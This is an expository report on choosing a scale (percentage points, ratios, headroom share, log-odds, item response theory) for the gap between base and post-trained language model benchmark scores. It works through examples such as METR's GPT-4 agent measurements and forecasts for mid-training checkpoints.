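# Choosing a scale for the gap between base and post-trained model performance

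## What the gap is and why its unit matters

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. This produces a base model, which can continue any passage but has had no dedicated training as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into a usable product. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on worked examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check. A model usually scores higher on a test after post-training, and the gap is the difference between its scores before and after.

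Suppose post-training raises a model's score from 5% to 30%. That is a rise of 25 percentage points, a sixfold increase in the score, and an eightfold increase in the odds of success. With more information, one could also express the gap as how many times more pre-training the base model would have needed to reach 30% without post-training. All of these describe the same two scores correctly, but they give different predictions when someone uses the gap measured on one model to predict the score of another.

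### Scores, checkpoints and elicitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Few benchmarks use the whole range from 0 to 100%. The floor is the score from random guessing, which is 25% on four-option questions and near zero on a test that asks for working software. The ceiling is the highest score the test allows in practice, and bad answer keys pull it below 100%. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin et al., 2026) audited 1,682 multiple-choice questions from APTBench, a benchmark for base models, and found some whose official answer was wrong or was not the only right one, so even a flawless model would lose marks. Headroom is the distance from a model's score up to the ceiling, and post-training cannot produce a gain larger than that.

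Pre-training a large model can take months, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as they go. A natural measure of a run's progress is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on pre-training so far, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as the most compute-intensive stage of development, which is why a developer would like to know early whether a run is going well.

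Elicitation means any step that brings out performance a model's pre-training already supports, whether by further training, prompting or tools. It matters because models often fail tests for mundane reasons. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, separates "spurious" failures from "real" ones in its elicitation guidelines. Spurious failures include ignoring the required answer format or submitting unchecked work with plenty of budget left, and a little training or a better prompt fixes them. Reasoning wrongly about a hard technical concept is a real failure, with no such obvious fix. METR offered these categories as informed guesses and had not yet tested whether actual failures fall neatly into them.

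Post-training removes many spurious failures, and it may also add abilities that the base model lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) reserves "elicitation" for training that makes already reachable behaviour more reliable, and "creation" for training that extends what the model can reach. Either can raise the score, so the size of the gap does not show whether post-training added abilities.

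### The practical task

A developer partway through pre-training wants to know how a checkpoint would score after post-training, partly to save money. Yu and colleagues point out that a developer must choose which checkpoint to post-train before its abilities as an agent (a model that works through a task step by step with tools) are visible. Finding out requires a full round of training and testing.

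Safety is the other motive. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, has developers of the most advanced models run lighter tests at trigger points throughout development, which they may define by training compute. (The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belong in this class.) When developers judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for capabilities the tests failed to bring out and for improvements made after testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies' commitments, includes both testing during training and trying to bring out a model's full capabilities. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that many biosafety evaluations take place after post-training, because that gives the best picture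 of what the model can do.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* that fine-tuning every checkpoint before testing it adds cost and changes the model under test. Testing the base model directly is also difficult, because agent benchmarks require a model to hold a multi-turn exchange and call tools in a prescribed format. Qin and colleagues therefore recast each task as a document for the base model to continue. They supplied the first three steps from another model's attempt, and gave one hint if the model repeated itself or tried to submit without editing anything. They tested nine checkpoints from a single training run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. The success rate on a single attempt was 10% at the end of the second of five training stages, 27% after the third and 31% after the fifth.

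So a developer can get base scores in the middle of a run, with some effort. They still need the correction from the base score to the post-trained one.

### The correction as one formula

The obvious way to estimate the correction is to measure the gap on a finished model, for which both scores exist, and add it to the checkpoint's base score. But the result depends on the unit used for the gap.

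Let *g* be the scale, a function that converts a success rate into the chosen unit, and let δ be the gap on that scale:

δ = *g*(post-trained score) − *g*(base score), measured on the finished model

forecast = *g*⁻¹( *g*(base score of the checkpoint) + δ )

The developer converts the checkpoint's score into the unit with *g*, adds the gap δ, and converts back with the inverse function *g*⁻¹. If *g* leaves the score unchanged, adding δ adds percentage points. If *g* is the logarithm of the score, adding δ multiplies the score by a fixed ratio. If *g* is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), adding δ multiplies the odds. If *g* gives the logarithm of the training compute at which base models reach a given score, adding δ multiplies the compute.

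The forecast is right only if the checkpoint has the same gap δ, measured on *g*, as the finished models had. This is an empirical claim about post-training that the algebra doesn't guarantee, and it can hold on one scale while failing on the others.

Some evidence supports borrowing a gap from a finished run. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) measured how well the gains on individual problems in one reinforcement learning run predicted the gains in another run from the same base model. With independent samples of the base model's performance, the correlation was 0.37 for one base model and 0.28 for a second. The best signal computable from the base model alone reached 0.28 and 0.16. These correlations are modest, and predicting gains between runs that share a base model is easier than carrying a gap to a new checkpoint.

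### METR's measurement of GPT-4

A study METR published in March 2024 is a clear early example. Its models are long out of date, but METR had access to the base version of GPT-4 and described the gap in two different units.

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. They included building a small web server, repairing a broken one, making rough numerical estimates, and answering hard science questions with the help of a browser. The GPT-4 base model and the later releases ran inside the same simple program, which let them issue commands and run Python code. The base model, whose prompt included a demonstration of how an agent behaves, succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release of GPT-4 succeeded on 30±6% (the margins are 95% confidence intervals). METR reported a gain of 26 percentage points, but the rest of this report uses 25, the difference between the rounded scores. METR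 then made additions that included better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions. These raised the score to 38±6%, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

The second unit was a step between models. METR said the effect of OpenAI's post-training was comparable to replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate agent. This is a rough precursor to the compute multiple, though METR gave no compute figure for the step.

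METR acknowledged weaknesses that could have made the gap look too large or too small. It spent only a day or two improving the base model's performance, and more effort would probably have raised the 5% and narrowed the gap. It also chose tasks at a difficulty likely to separate these agents, in some families only after a related model had succeeded at least once, which may have inflated the differences. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, so its attempts at further improvement may have fallen well short of what was possible. It also developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 before applying them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If GPT-3.5 Turbo could have scored higher, the step between the two models was smaller than measured, and the post-training gap was worth more than one such step.

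Another problem with the comparison is that it matches the two gains by their size in percentage points. The GPT-4 version of the elaborate agent scored 38%, so a gain of 25 points would have started from about 13%. Going from 13% to 38% multiplies the odds of success by about 4. Going from 5% to 30% multiplies them by about 8, or twice as much, so even whether the two gains are "comparable" depends on the choice of scale.

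### Carrying the gap to a checkpoint at 20%

Now take an unfinished model whose checkpoint scores 20% on the same 195 tasks, and apply METR's gap to it.

| Scale | Gap from 5% to 30% | Forecast from a base score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +25 points | 45% |
| Ratio | ×6 | 120%, which is impossible |
| Log-odds | odds ×8.1 (a shift of 2.1) | 67% |
| Compute multiple | roughly GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 | no figure without a reference curve |

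A score of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and a score of 30% means odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.429, so post-training multiplied the odds by 8.1. The checkpoint's odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying these by 8.1 gives odds of 2.04, which correspond to a success rate of 2.04/3.04, or 67%.

To use the compute multiple, the developer needs a reference curve, a fitted line of base-model score against training compute. The developer finds the compute at which the curve passes 20%, multiplies it by the factor that post-training was worth, and reads off the score at the new level of compute. METR's comparison names two models but gives no curve, so the developer cannot complete the calculation from it.

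The ratio is unusable in this case. The other two units give forecasts of 45% and 67%. These differ by 22 points, nearly the size of the gap itself. A developer whose safety policy called for stronger safeguards at 50% would add them under one unit but not the other.

Measurement error also affects the forecast differently on each scale. If the true base score were 3% or 7%, with the post-trained score still at 30%, the forecast in points would be 47% or 43%. The forecast in odds would be 78% or 59%, because a small error in a score near zero changes its odds by a large factor. This is a reason to measure low base scores carefully, but it isn't evidence that the gap is steadier in points.

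### What one pair of scores cannot settle

METR's two scores are not enough to choose between 45% and 67%. Every scale reproduces the step from 5% to 30% exactly, because δ is calculated from that step. Telling the scales apart requires several pairs of scores with different starting values.

The pairs also have to come from the same kind of test, because a base score depends heavily on how hard the tester tries to get a good score. Yu and colleagues report that base models stay near zero on SWE-bench Verified when they must complete whole tasks. Qin and colleagues used their adapted set-up to test six base models on the same benchmark and got scores between 7% and 38%. One of the six, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 22% with one agent program and 33% with another. A gap measured against a near-zero base score would badly overcorrect the score of a checkpoint tested with a set-up like Qin and colleagues'.

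No scale can remove all the variation in the gap. Qin and colleagues list two models with similar base scores but very different scores after post-training. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B went from 34% to 49%, a gain of 15 points, and MiMo-V2.5 went from 38% to 74%, a gain of 36 points. In odds, the gains are factors of 1.9 and 4.7, so they still differ widely. Part of the difference may come from the test, since the base and post-trained versions ran under different set-ups. But a scale converts only the scores, so it cannot account for differences in how the models were post-trained.

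*No Second Run* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same difficulty. Between two checkpoints, the average base score fell from 61.41 to 60.76, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 66.22 to 66.83. The gap therefore grew on any scale that preserves the order of the scores, though each change is under one point and could be noise. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared base models with what post-trained models attain at similar compute, and found that the gap also depends on the task.

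A scale can therefore at most remove the part of the variation that comes from where the base score sits between floor and ceiling. The size of that part depends on how much the models, tasks and post-training methods differ in other ways.

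## Accuracy differences, ratios and shares of the remaining headroom

The simplest scales need nothing but the two scores. Call the base score *p*₀ and the post-trained score *p*₁, both as fractions between 0 and 1. Four measures of the gap follow directly:

- the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀
- the success ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀
- the error ratio, (1−*p*₁)/(1−*p*₀), which is the fraction of the base model's error rate that remains after post-training
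- the share of headroom closed, (*p*₁−*p*₀)/(1−*p*₀)

The share of headroom closed is always 1 minus the error ratio, so these two measures make the same forecast.

| Change in score | Difference | Success ratio | Error ratio | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 30% | 25 points | 6.0 | 0.74 | 26% |
| 10% to 15% | 5 points | 1.5 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 90% to 95% | 5 points | 1.06 | 0.50 | 50% |

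METR's GPT-4 gap, in the first row, gives another forecast for the checkpoint at 20%. Multiplying the checkpoint's 80% error rate by 0.74 gives 59%, so the forecast is 41%, compared with 45% using percentage points and 67% using log-odds. This forecast is also the least sensitive to errors in GPT-4's low base score. If the true base score were 3% or 7%, the forecast would change only to 42% or 40%.

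### Where differences and success ratios run out

Because no score can exceed 1, the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is at most 1 − *p*₀, and the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ is at most 1/*p*₀. Both limits fall as the base score rises. A gain of 25 points is impossible from any base score above 75%, and a sixfold gain is impossible from any base score above 17%. So neither measure can stay steady over the whole range of base scores, and either may start shrinking well before it reaches its limit.

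Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, gives the same warning in its handbook. If 66% of untreated patients have some outcome, no treatment can multiply that rate by more than about 1.5. Applying a ratio from one trial to patients with a higher starting rate can therefore predict a rate above 100%. The same problem can arise when a developer applies a ratio measured on a weak base model to a stronger checkpoint.

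The error ratio has no such limit for gains. Multiplying a checkpoint's error rate by any number between 0 and 1 gives a possible score, whatever the starting point. The ratio could therefore stay steady, though the algebra doesn't show that it does. When the ceiling *c* is below 100%, the share of headroom closed must be calculated as (*p*₁−*p*₀)/(*c*−*p*₀). A rise from 80% to 85% closes half the headroom if the ceiling is 90%, but a quarter if it is 100%.

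### Counting successes or counting failures

The ratio of success rates and the ratio of error rates can rank the same two gains in opposite orders. A five-point gain from 90% to 95% raises the success rate by about 6% and halves the error rate, while a five-point gain from 10% to 15% raises the success rate by half and cuts the error rate by about 6%. As Cochrane notes, swapping success and failure changes only the sign of a difference but can change a ratio substantially.

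Medical statisticians have long had an answer to whether to count successes or failures. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, traces it to a 1958 article by Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, who argued for dividing by the number of people the treatment could have affected. Post-training can raise a score only by turning the base model's failures into successes, so this rule makes those failures the denominator and favours the error ratio.

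*Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the reasoning with Russian roulette. The game kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have survived the study period. It causes few extra deaths in a frail population, because many players would have died anyway, but the survival rate falls to five-sixths of its former level in every population. Similarly, if post-training repairs one in six of a base model's failures and spoils none of its successes, a base score of 5% rises by 16 points and a base score of 80% by 3 points, while the error ratio is five-sixths both times. Repairing METR's "spurious" failures would also give a constant error ratio if they made up the same share of all failures at every checkpoint.

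A different mechanism keeps the success ratio constant. If a base model finds the right answer to some share of the questions but puts it in a usable form only one time in six, post-training that fixes only the form will raise the score sixfold, whatever that share is. In the medical equivalent, an outcome cannot occur in certain people without the drug. Huitfeldt considers such patterns rare in biology, partly because traits of this kind would already have affected our ancestors, who had no modern drugs. This evolutionary argument doesn't apply to language models, and base models are known to fail by giving answers in an unusable format. However, the mechanism cannot be equally strong for every checkpoint. A checkpoint that scores 20% cannot be losing five out of six of its right answers, because it would have to know the answers to 120% of the questions.

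Real post-training probably does some of both, so reasoning about mechanisms narrows the choice without settling it.

### Experience with the headroom share in teaching

For decades, physics teachers have compared courses by the share of headroom that students close between tests on the same concepts before and after the course. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* calls this the "average normalized gain". A class that goes from 44% to 63% has gained 19 of a possible 56 points, or 0.34. The measure was appealing partly because it hardly depended on where a class started. Bao (2007), in *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement*, gives the correlation between normalized gain and starting score in Hake's survey of 62 courses as 0.02.

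Later studies disagree about whether this holds in general. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (2016) cites a study of 38 classes by Coletta and Phillips in which the correlation was 0.63, but found no correlation in its own larger data set after correcting for the test and the teaching method. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) examined 4,551 students in 89 courses and concluded that the measure favours groups with high starting scores.

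It is hard to know how much of this comes from the choice of scale. Stronger base models may gain more from the same post-training, just as students who start ahead may learn more from the same course. A correlation between base score and headroom share would not be enough to tell a real difference in gains from the effect of a badly chosen unit.

### Guessing and scores near zero

Suppose post-training raises a model's score from 26% to 60% on a four-option test, where random guessing would score 25%. The ratio of the raw scores is 2.3. If we count only the points above chance, the model went from 1 to 35, a ratio of 35. Neither ratio is very useful, because the raw one counts lucky guesses as ability and the corrected one depends almost entirely on the base model's single point above chance. With 1,000 questions, a score of 26% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so it isn't enough evidence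 that the base model beat chance.

The other measures cope better. The difference is 34 points with or without subtracting the 25, and the share of headroom closed is 34/74, or 46%. Rescaling both scores so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1 leaves that 46% unchanged, because the rescaling divides the gain and the headroom by the same number. (Correcting for chance within a logistic model is a separate matter, which belongs with log-odds.)

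A base score of zero makes the success ratio undefined. The usual correction, which Cochrane describes, adds half a case to each count of successes and failures. If a base model solves 0 of 100 tasks and the post-trained model solves 30, the corrected ratio is 30.5/0.5, or 61. On a test twice as long with the same success rates, it would be 60.5/0.5, or 121. The ratio then mostly reflects the length of the test. This case is realistic, since Yu and colleagues found that base models scored near zero when asked to complete whole software repairs.

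### What speaks for percentage points

Accuracy differences cause problems near the ceiling, but they have practical advantages. A gap of 25 points means 25 more successes per 100 tasks, which is usually what a user or a safety team wants to know. The difference is also defined when the base model solves no tasks.

The overall accuracy difference is also the average of the differences within groups of items, weighted by group size. If a benchmark has two equally large groups of tasks, and post-training lifts the first from 2% to 10% and the second from 50% to 60%, the overall score rises from 26% to 35%. The gain of 9 points is the plain average of 8 and 10. The success ratios are 5 and 1.2, which average 3.1, but the overall ratio is only 1.35. Weighting each group's ratio by its base score gives the correct overall ratio. Error ratios must likewise be weighted by each group's base error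 rate. No such weights exist for odds ratios. In an invented example from Colnet and colleagues, a treatment changes the odds sixfold in each of two groups, but only about fourfold in the two groups combined.

A measure that averages well can still vary from one group to another. In a medical case that Colnet and colleagues discuss, drugs for high blood pressure cut the five-year risk of stroke to 60% of its former level in patients at mild risk and in patients at moderate risk. The reductions were 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second. Using one group's point reduction to predict the other's would therefore have been wrong by a factor of 13, while using the ratio would have given the right answer.

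The standard error of a difference is easy to calculate too, provided that both models answer the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working from the difference *d*ᵢ between the two models' scores on each question *i*. With *n* questions and an average difference *D*,

SE(*p*₁ − *p*₀) = √[ Σ(*d*ᵢ − *D*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ]

Pairing helps because two models tend to do badly on the same questions, so the gap between their scores is less uncertain than it would seem from the separate standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing in general.

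When each answer is simply right or wrong, two numbers are enough. Let *a* be the share of questions that only the post-trained model gets right, and *b* the share that only the base model gets right. For a large test, the standard errors are approximately:

- difference: √[ (*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n* ]
- logarithm of the success ratio: √[ (*a* + *b*) / (*n* *p*₀ *p*₁) ]
- logarithm of the error ratio: √[ (*a* + *b*) / (*n* (1−*p*₀)(1−*p*₁)) ]

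Suppose post-training raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 45% on 500 questions, with 27% of the questions changing from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. The standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, whereas ignoring the pairing would give 2.9. The 95% intervals are 21 to 29 points for the difference, 1.9 to 2.6 for the success ratio, and 26% to 36% for the share of headroom closed. Success ratios are very unstable at low base scores because *p*₀ is in the denominator of the second formula.

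These formulas assume independent questions. When questions come in related groups, the analyst has to treat each group as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence. METR's 195 tasks came in 12 families, so the analyst should account for clustering there too.

The choice between points and log-odds hardly matters when all the scores lie between about 30% and 70%, because equal steps in points are then roughly equal steps in log-odds. Going from 45% to 55% shifts the log-odds by 0.40, and going from 30% to 40% shifts them by 0.44, but going from 5% to 15% shifts them by 1.21. If a finished model rose from 35% to 50%, for example, both scales give a forecast of 60% for a checkpoint at 45%. A developer who can choose the test can therefore avoid much of the problem by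 picking one of medium difficulty.

### The fraction of the gap recovered

Research on elicitation often uses another unit, which divides the gain from one method by the gain from a stronger reference method:

fraction recovered = (score with the method − *p*₀) / (score with the reference method − *p*₀)

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits the measure to Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. They used the weak model's score in place of *p*₀, and the score of the strong model trained on correct labels as the reference.

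Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, applied the idea to fine-tuning. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. The researchers trained only a small random subset and measured how much of the performance gap between the untouched pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one this recovered. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Recovery rose with the number of trained parameters along a logistic, S-shaped curve across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

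So few numbers can hold very little new knowledge, so the result suggests that much of the fully fine-tuned model's advantage came from abilities the pre-trained model already had. The fraction alone does not prove this, since teaching the model a new ability would also raise its score. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two cases by measuring how much information the model had to absorb from the training data.

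The fraction recovered is good for ranking methods. On one model and one test, both end points stay fixed, so a method with a higher score always has a higher fraction. The fraction also puts tests with different gaps on a common scale. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average score over six mathematics tests was 40.3% before this training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters recovered 66% of the gain from training all of them.

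A small gap makes the fraction unreliable, because the gap is the denominator. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, training 13 parameters raised the same model's accuracy from 88.2% to 91.8%, while training all of them raised it to 91.7%, which makes the fraction 103%. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), an uncertainty of 0.9 points in accuracy becomes 4.2 points in the fraction recovered. If the reference method does worse than the starting model, the fraction is meaningless. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) leaves the entries blank for two tests where this happened with one pair of models.

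A more basic problem with using the fraction in a forecast is that its denominator contains the score after full training, which is the number the developer is trying to predict. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure with the same problem, dividing the result of training a small part of a model by the result of training without that restriction. This doesn't matter for the paper's purpose, which is to look for hidden behaviours in finished models, because the full training can be run first.

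If training 100 parameters recovered half the gap on a finished model, a developer might estimate the gap at a checkpoint by training 100 parameters there and doubling the gain. But this requires a new training run at every checkpoint, doubles the measurement error along with the gain, and assumes that the fraction stays at one half. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach the same share of their best performance, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

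## Log-odds shifts

The log-odds, or logit, of a score is the natural logarithm of its odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate. On this scale the gap is the shift from the base score *p*₀ to the post-trained score *p*₁:

logit(*p*) = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

δ = logit(*p*₁) − logit(*p*₀)

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Lower scores have negative log-odds and higher scores have positive ones. Log-odds have no limit in either direction, so adding a shift δ to the log-odds of any base score between 0 and 100% always gives another score between 0 and 100%. Counting failures instead of successes changes the sign of δ but not its size.

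Adding δ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by *e*^δ, a property that *Instruction Capacity* (2026) uses to put several influences on a language model's success rate into one unit. A shift of 1.0 always multiplies the odds by 2.72, but its size in percentage points depends on the starting score:

| Base score | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after a shift of 1.0 | 12.5% | 23.2% | 47.5% | 73.1% | 89.1% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
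| Gain in points | 7.5 | 13.2 | 22.5 | 23.1 | 14.1 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

For a small shift δ, the gain is roughly δ × *p*(1−*p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. If post-training adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, gains in points will be large for middling models and small for weak and strong ones.

### From raw counts to a shift and back

The earlier model's accuracy rose from 20% to 45% on 500 questions. Its log-odds rose from −1.39 to −0.20, so δ is 1.19. A checkpoint at 10% has log-odds of −2.20, and adding δ gives −1.01. The inverse function, *p* = 1/(1+*e*^−*x*), converts this to a score of 27%.

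The standard error needs only four counts. If the base model has *s*₀ successes and *f*₀ failures, and the post-trained model has *s*₁ and *f*₁, the usual estimate, given in *Bias caused by sampling error in meta-analysis with small sample sizes*, is

SE(δ) = √( 1/*s*₀ + 1/*f*₀ + 1/*s*₁ + 1/*f*₁ )

The counts are 100, 400, 225 and 275, which give a standard error of 0.14. The smallest count contributes most to the sum of reciprocals. With only five successes for the base model, the standard error would be at least 0.45 however well the post-trained model did.

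This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. When both models answer the same *n* questions, and *r* is the share that both get right, the analyst should subtract 2(*r* − *p*₀*p*₁) / (*n* *p*₀(1−*p*₀)*p*₁(1−*p*₁)) from the sum before taking the square root. With the earlier split of 27% newly right and 2% newly wrong, *r* is 18% and the standard error falls to 0.11. The 95% interval for δ is then 0.98 to 1.40, and the forecast for the checkpoint at 10% runs from 23% to 31%. This range does not account for error in the checkpoint's score.

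The log-odds are minus infinity for a score of 0% and plus infinity for a score of 100%. The correction that adds half a case to each count works here too, making both values finite. According to *Estimation of heterogeneity variance based on a generalized Q statistic in meta‐analysis*, it also gives the least biased estimate of the log-odds.

Smoothing cannot supply the missing information, though. In the earlier case of 0 and 30 successes in 100 tasks, the smoothed δ is 4.5 with a standard error of 1.4. *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* attributes another correction to Jewell and describes it as disputed. This correction adds 1 to only two of the four counts and would give 3.7. Reporting a bound is more honest. Zero successes in 100 tasks are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so if we take the 30% as exact, δ is at least 2.6.

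### The model that would make the shift steady

So far the log-odds are only a convenient unit. The reason to expect a steady gap on this scale comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. An item is a single question. The simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter logistic model, gives each test taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*:

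P(correct) = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1+*e*^−*x*)

Because σ is the logistic function, the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − *b*. If post-training adds a fixed amount of ability, δ, the log-odds on each item rise by exactly δ, from θ − *b* to θ + δ − *b*. The rise does not depend on θ or *b*, so a shift measured on a weak finished model would apply unchanged to a stronger checkpoint and to harder questions.

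Post-training need not shift log-odds by a constant amount. If it fixes one in six of the base model's failures, as in the Russian roulette example, the error ratio is constant but the log-odds shift varies with the base model's performance. Log-odds would rise by 1.61 for a base model at 5% and by 0.22 for one at 80%.

The added ability may also help on some questions more than others. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch model by placing models and items on a shared map, where the distance between a model and an item affects the chance of success. Post-training could move a model closer to coding questions and away from trivia, in which case there would be no single δ, even on one benchmark.

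### Different slopes for different tests

Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used a two-parameter model that gives each item *j* a discrimination *a*ⱼ as well as a difficulty *b*ⱼ:

P(model *i* answers item *j* correctly) = σ( *a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ) )

If post-training adds Δθ to ability, the log-odds of a correct answer on item *j* shift by *a*ⱼΔθ, where *a*ⱼ is the item's discrimination. With Δθ = 1, the chance of a correct answer goes from 50% to 62% on an item with a discrimination of 0.5, and from 50% to 88% on one with a discrimination of 2. Low-discrimination items are often faulty, and Hofmann and colleagues found that many of them had wrong labels.

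They fitted this model to results from 102 language models and used it to track checkpoints during pre-training, choosing items to suit each checkpoint's ability. Near the end of one run, OLMo2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fluctuated around a constant level, while its estimated ability kept rising. An ability scale can therefore show progress that isn't visible in an average score.

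Hofmann and colleagues left post-trained models out of the 102 because their subject was pre-training, so the difficulties describe how hard the questions are for base models. This complicates measuring a post-training gap, since a question that base models get wrong only because of its answer format could become one of the easiest after post-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. Their equation for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

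score(*m*, *b*) = σ( α_b (*C*_m − *D*_b) )

Here *C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The equation was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Capability has no natural zero or unit, so setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, another commonsense test, to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes both.

Under this equation, a capability gain of Δ*C* shifts the log-odds on benchmark *b* by α_bΔ*C*. For example, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high setting at 2.65, a difference of 0.56. On WinoGrande, which has a slope of 1, that difference shifts the log-odds by 0.56 and multiplies the odds by 1.75. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, it would shift the log-odds by 1.68 and multiply the odds by 5.4.

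When the developer measures the gap and makes the forecast on the same benchmark, the slope causes no error because it multiplies both shifts equally. To convert a gap measured on benchmark A into one on benchmark B, the developer must multiply δ by α_B/α_A. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses the same relation when it fits a straight line between models' log-odds on two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. The slope of that line converts shifts on one test into shifts on the other.

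The ability number itself, Δθ or Δ*C*, depends on a convention. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that such a scale has no intrinsic origin or unit. Doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty leaves Ho and colleagues' predicted scores unchanged, along with the shift δ on each benchmark. (Whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability is a separate question.)

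A single capability number also leaves much unexplained. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the equation explained 71% of the variance on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different skills. If they do so partly through post-training, δ will vary between benchmarks by more than the slopes can explain.

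### Correcting for guessing and for a ceiling

The plain logit assumes that scores can run from 0 to 100%. To allow for guessing, the three-parameter model, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits to language-model benchmarks, adds a floor *c*ⱼ to each item:

P(correct) = *c*ⱼ + (1 − *c*ⱼ) σ( *a*ⱼ(θ − *b*ⱼ) )

For a whole benchmark with a floor and a ceiling, the equivalent correction rescales the score before taking the logit:

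logit( (*p* − floor) / (ceiling − floor) ) = ln( (*p* − floor) / (ceiling − *p*) )

A score's corrected odds are its points above the floor divided by its points below the ceiling. Corrected odds *O* convert back to a score of (ceiling × *O* + floor)/(1 + *O*).

The correction can greatly change the shift when a score is near the floor. For the earlier model that went from 26% to 60% on a four-option test, the plain shift is 1.45. With a floor of 25%, the corrected odds go from 1/74 to 35/40, a log-odds shift of 4.17. But raising the base score by its standard error of 1.4 points cuts the corrected shift to 3.28, and lowering it by the same amount puts the model below the floor, where the corrected log-odds are undefined.

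The floor can also be uncertain. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that fitted floors are often below chance, perhaps because well-written wrong answers attract weak test takers. A floor of 20% instead of 25% would reduce the shift from 26% to 60% to 2.51. If the base score were 40%, the shift would be 1.25 with a 25% floor and 1.10 with a 20% floor. The practical solution is therefore to use a test on which the base model scores well above chance.

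An error in the ceiling has the same effect on high scores. The next table gives δ for two 25-point gains, one near the bottom of the scale and one near the top, with a floor of zero and different assumed ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling | δ for 5% to 30% | δ for 60% to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.10 | 1.33 |
| 95% | 2.12 | 1.60 |
| 90% | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 87% | 2.16 | 2.95 |

With a ceiling of 100%, post-training seems to have helped the stronger model less. At 90% the two shifts are identical, and at 87% the stronger model seems to have gained more. An analyst who chooses the ceiling can therefore make a gap appear to stay steady, grow or shrink as the base score rises. The ceiling should be set independently of the comparison, ideally from an audit of the answer key.

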